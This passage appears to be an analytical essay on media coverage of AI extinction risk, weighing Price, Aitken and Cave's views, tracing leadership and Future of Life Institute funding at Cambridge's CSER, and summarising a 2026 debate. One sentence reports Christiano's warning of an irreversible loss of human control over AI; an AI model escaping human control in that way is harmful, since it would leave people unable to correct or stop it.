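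Cristianini's complaint exposes a weakness in Price's principle. Anyone can imagine a catastrophe so terrible that even a tiny chance of it seems to require action, and nobody can investigate them all. Price relied on expert warnings to separate serious risks from fanciful ones, and pointed to Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist at Berkeley, as someone far from the fringe. But he acknowledged major figures on both sides. The unequal burden of proof is a reason not to dismiss Russell, but it is no guide to how much money or newspaper space his worry should get.

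Price and Aitken disagreed about whether such attention does harm. If every discussion of extinction lets companies avoid responsibility for biased software, as Aitken feared, then a false alarm also does damage, and the bar for such attention should be higher. Price saw no need to choose. He argued that good regulation would have to deal with present and future risks together, and that concentrating on either alone would be like tying one hand behind one's back. As far as McKie's article is concerned, Price has the stronger argument. Two or three sentences from Rees or Krueger would have left room for Drage on corporate power, and readers could then have judged Cave's opinion against another.

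### The institute and the centre by 2026

CSER is still one of the Institute for Technology and Humanity's three centres. According to the institute's *Academic staff* page, Cave now co-directs the institute with Anna Korhonen, who leads the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, and Drage is still at CFI.

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that had published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, helped to pay for Connelly's appointment as director of CSER. According to the institute's *University of Cambridge* grant page, which lists a recommended award of $1 million, its support funded a director for five years. This was worth including in an article about who holds power over AI, because a campaigning group on one side of the argument was helping to pay for the centre's leadership.

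Connelly left before the five years were up and took a post at Columbia as vice dean for AI initiatives. In late 2024 the centre advertised for a successor. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Director (Fixed term)* offered one year initially while the centre made the case for a permanent job. Sonja Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025. Her research covers nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* page. The University of Cambridge's *Unestablished Teaching Associate (Fixed Term)* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the centre was hiring a teaching associate for a new master's course in global risk and resilience.

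The argument that McKie left out was back in the news in autumn 2026, after a departing AI researcher, Jacob Coxon, wrote that people building the technology privately believed it could kill everyone within a decade. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had signed the 2023 statement and now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) replied that "AI" was too vague a name for a hazard, that more mundane harms were far more likely, and that the warnings had come just as AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was unsure how worried to be, but agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because the stakes were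 so high. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculated that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average.
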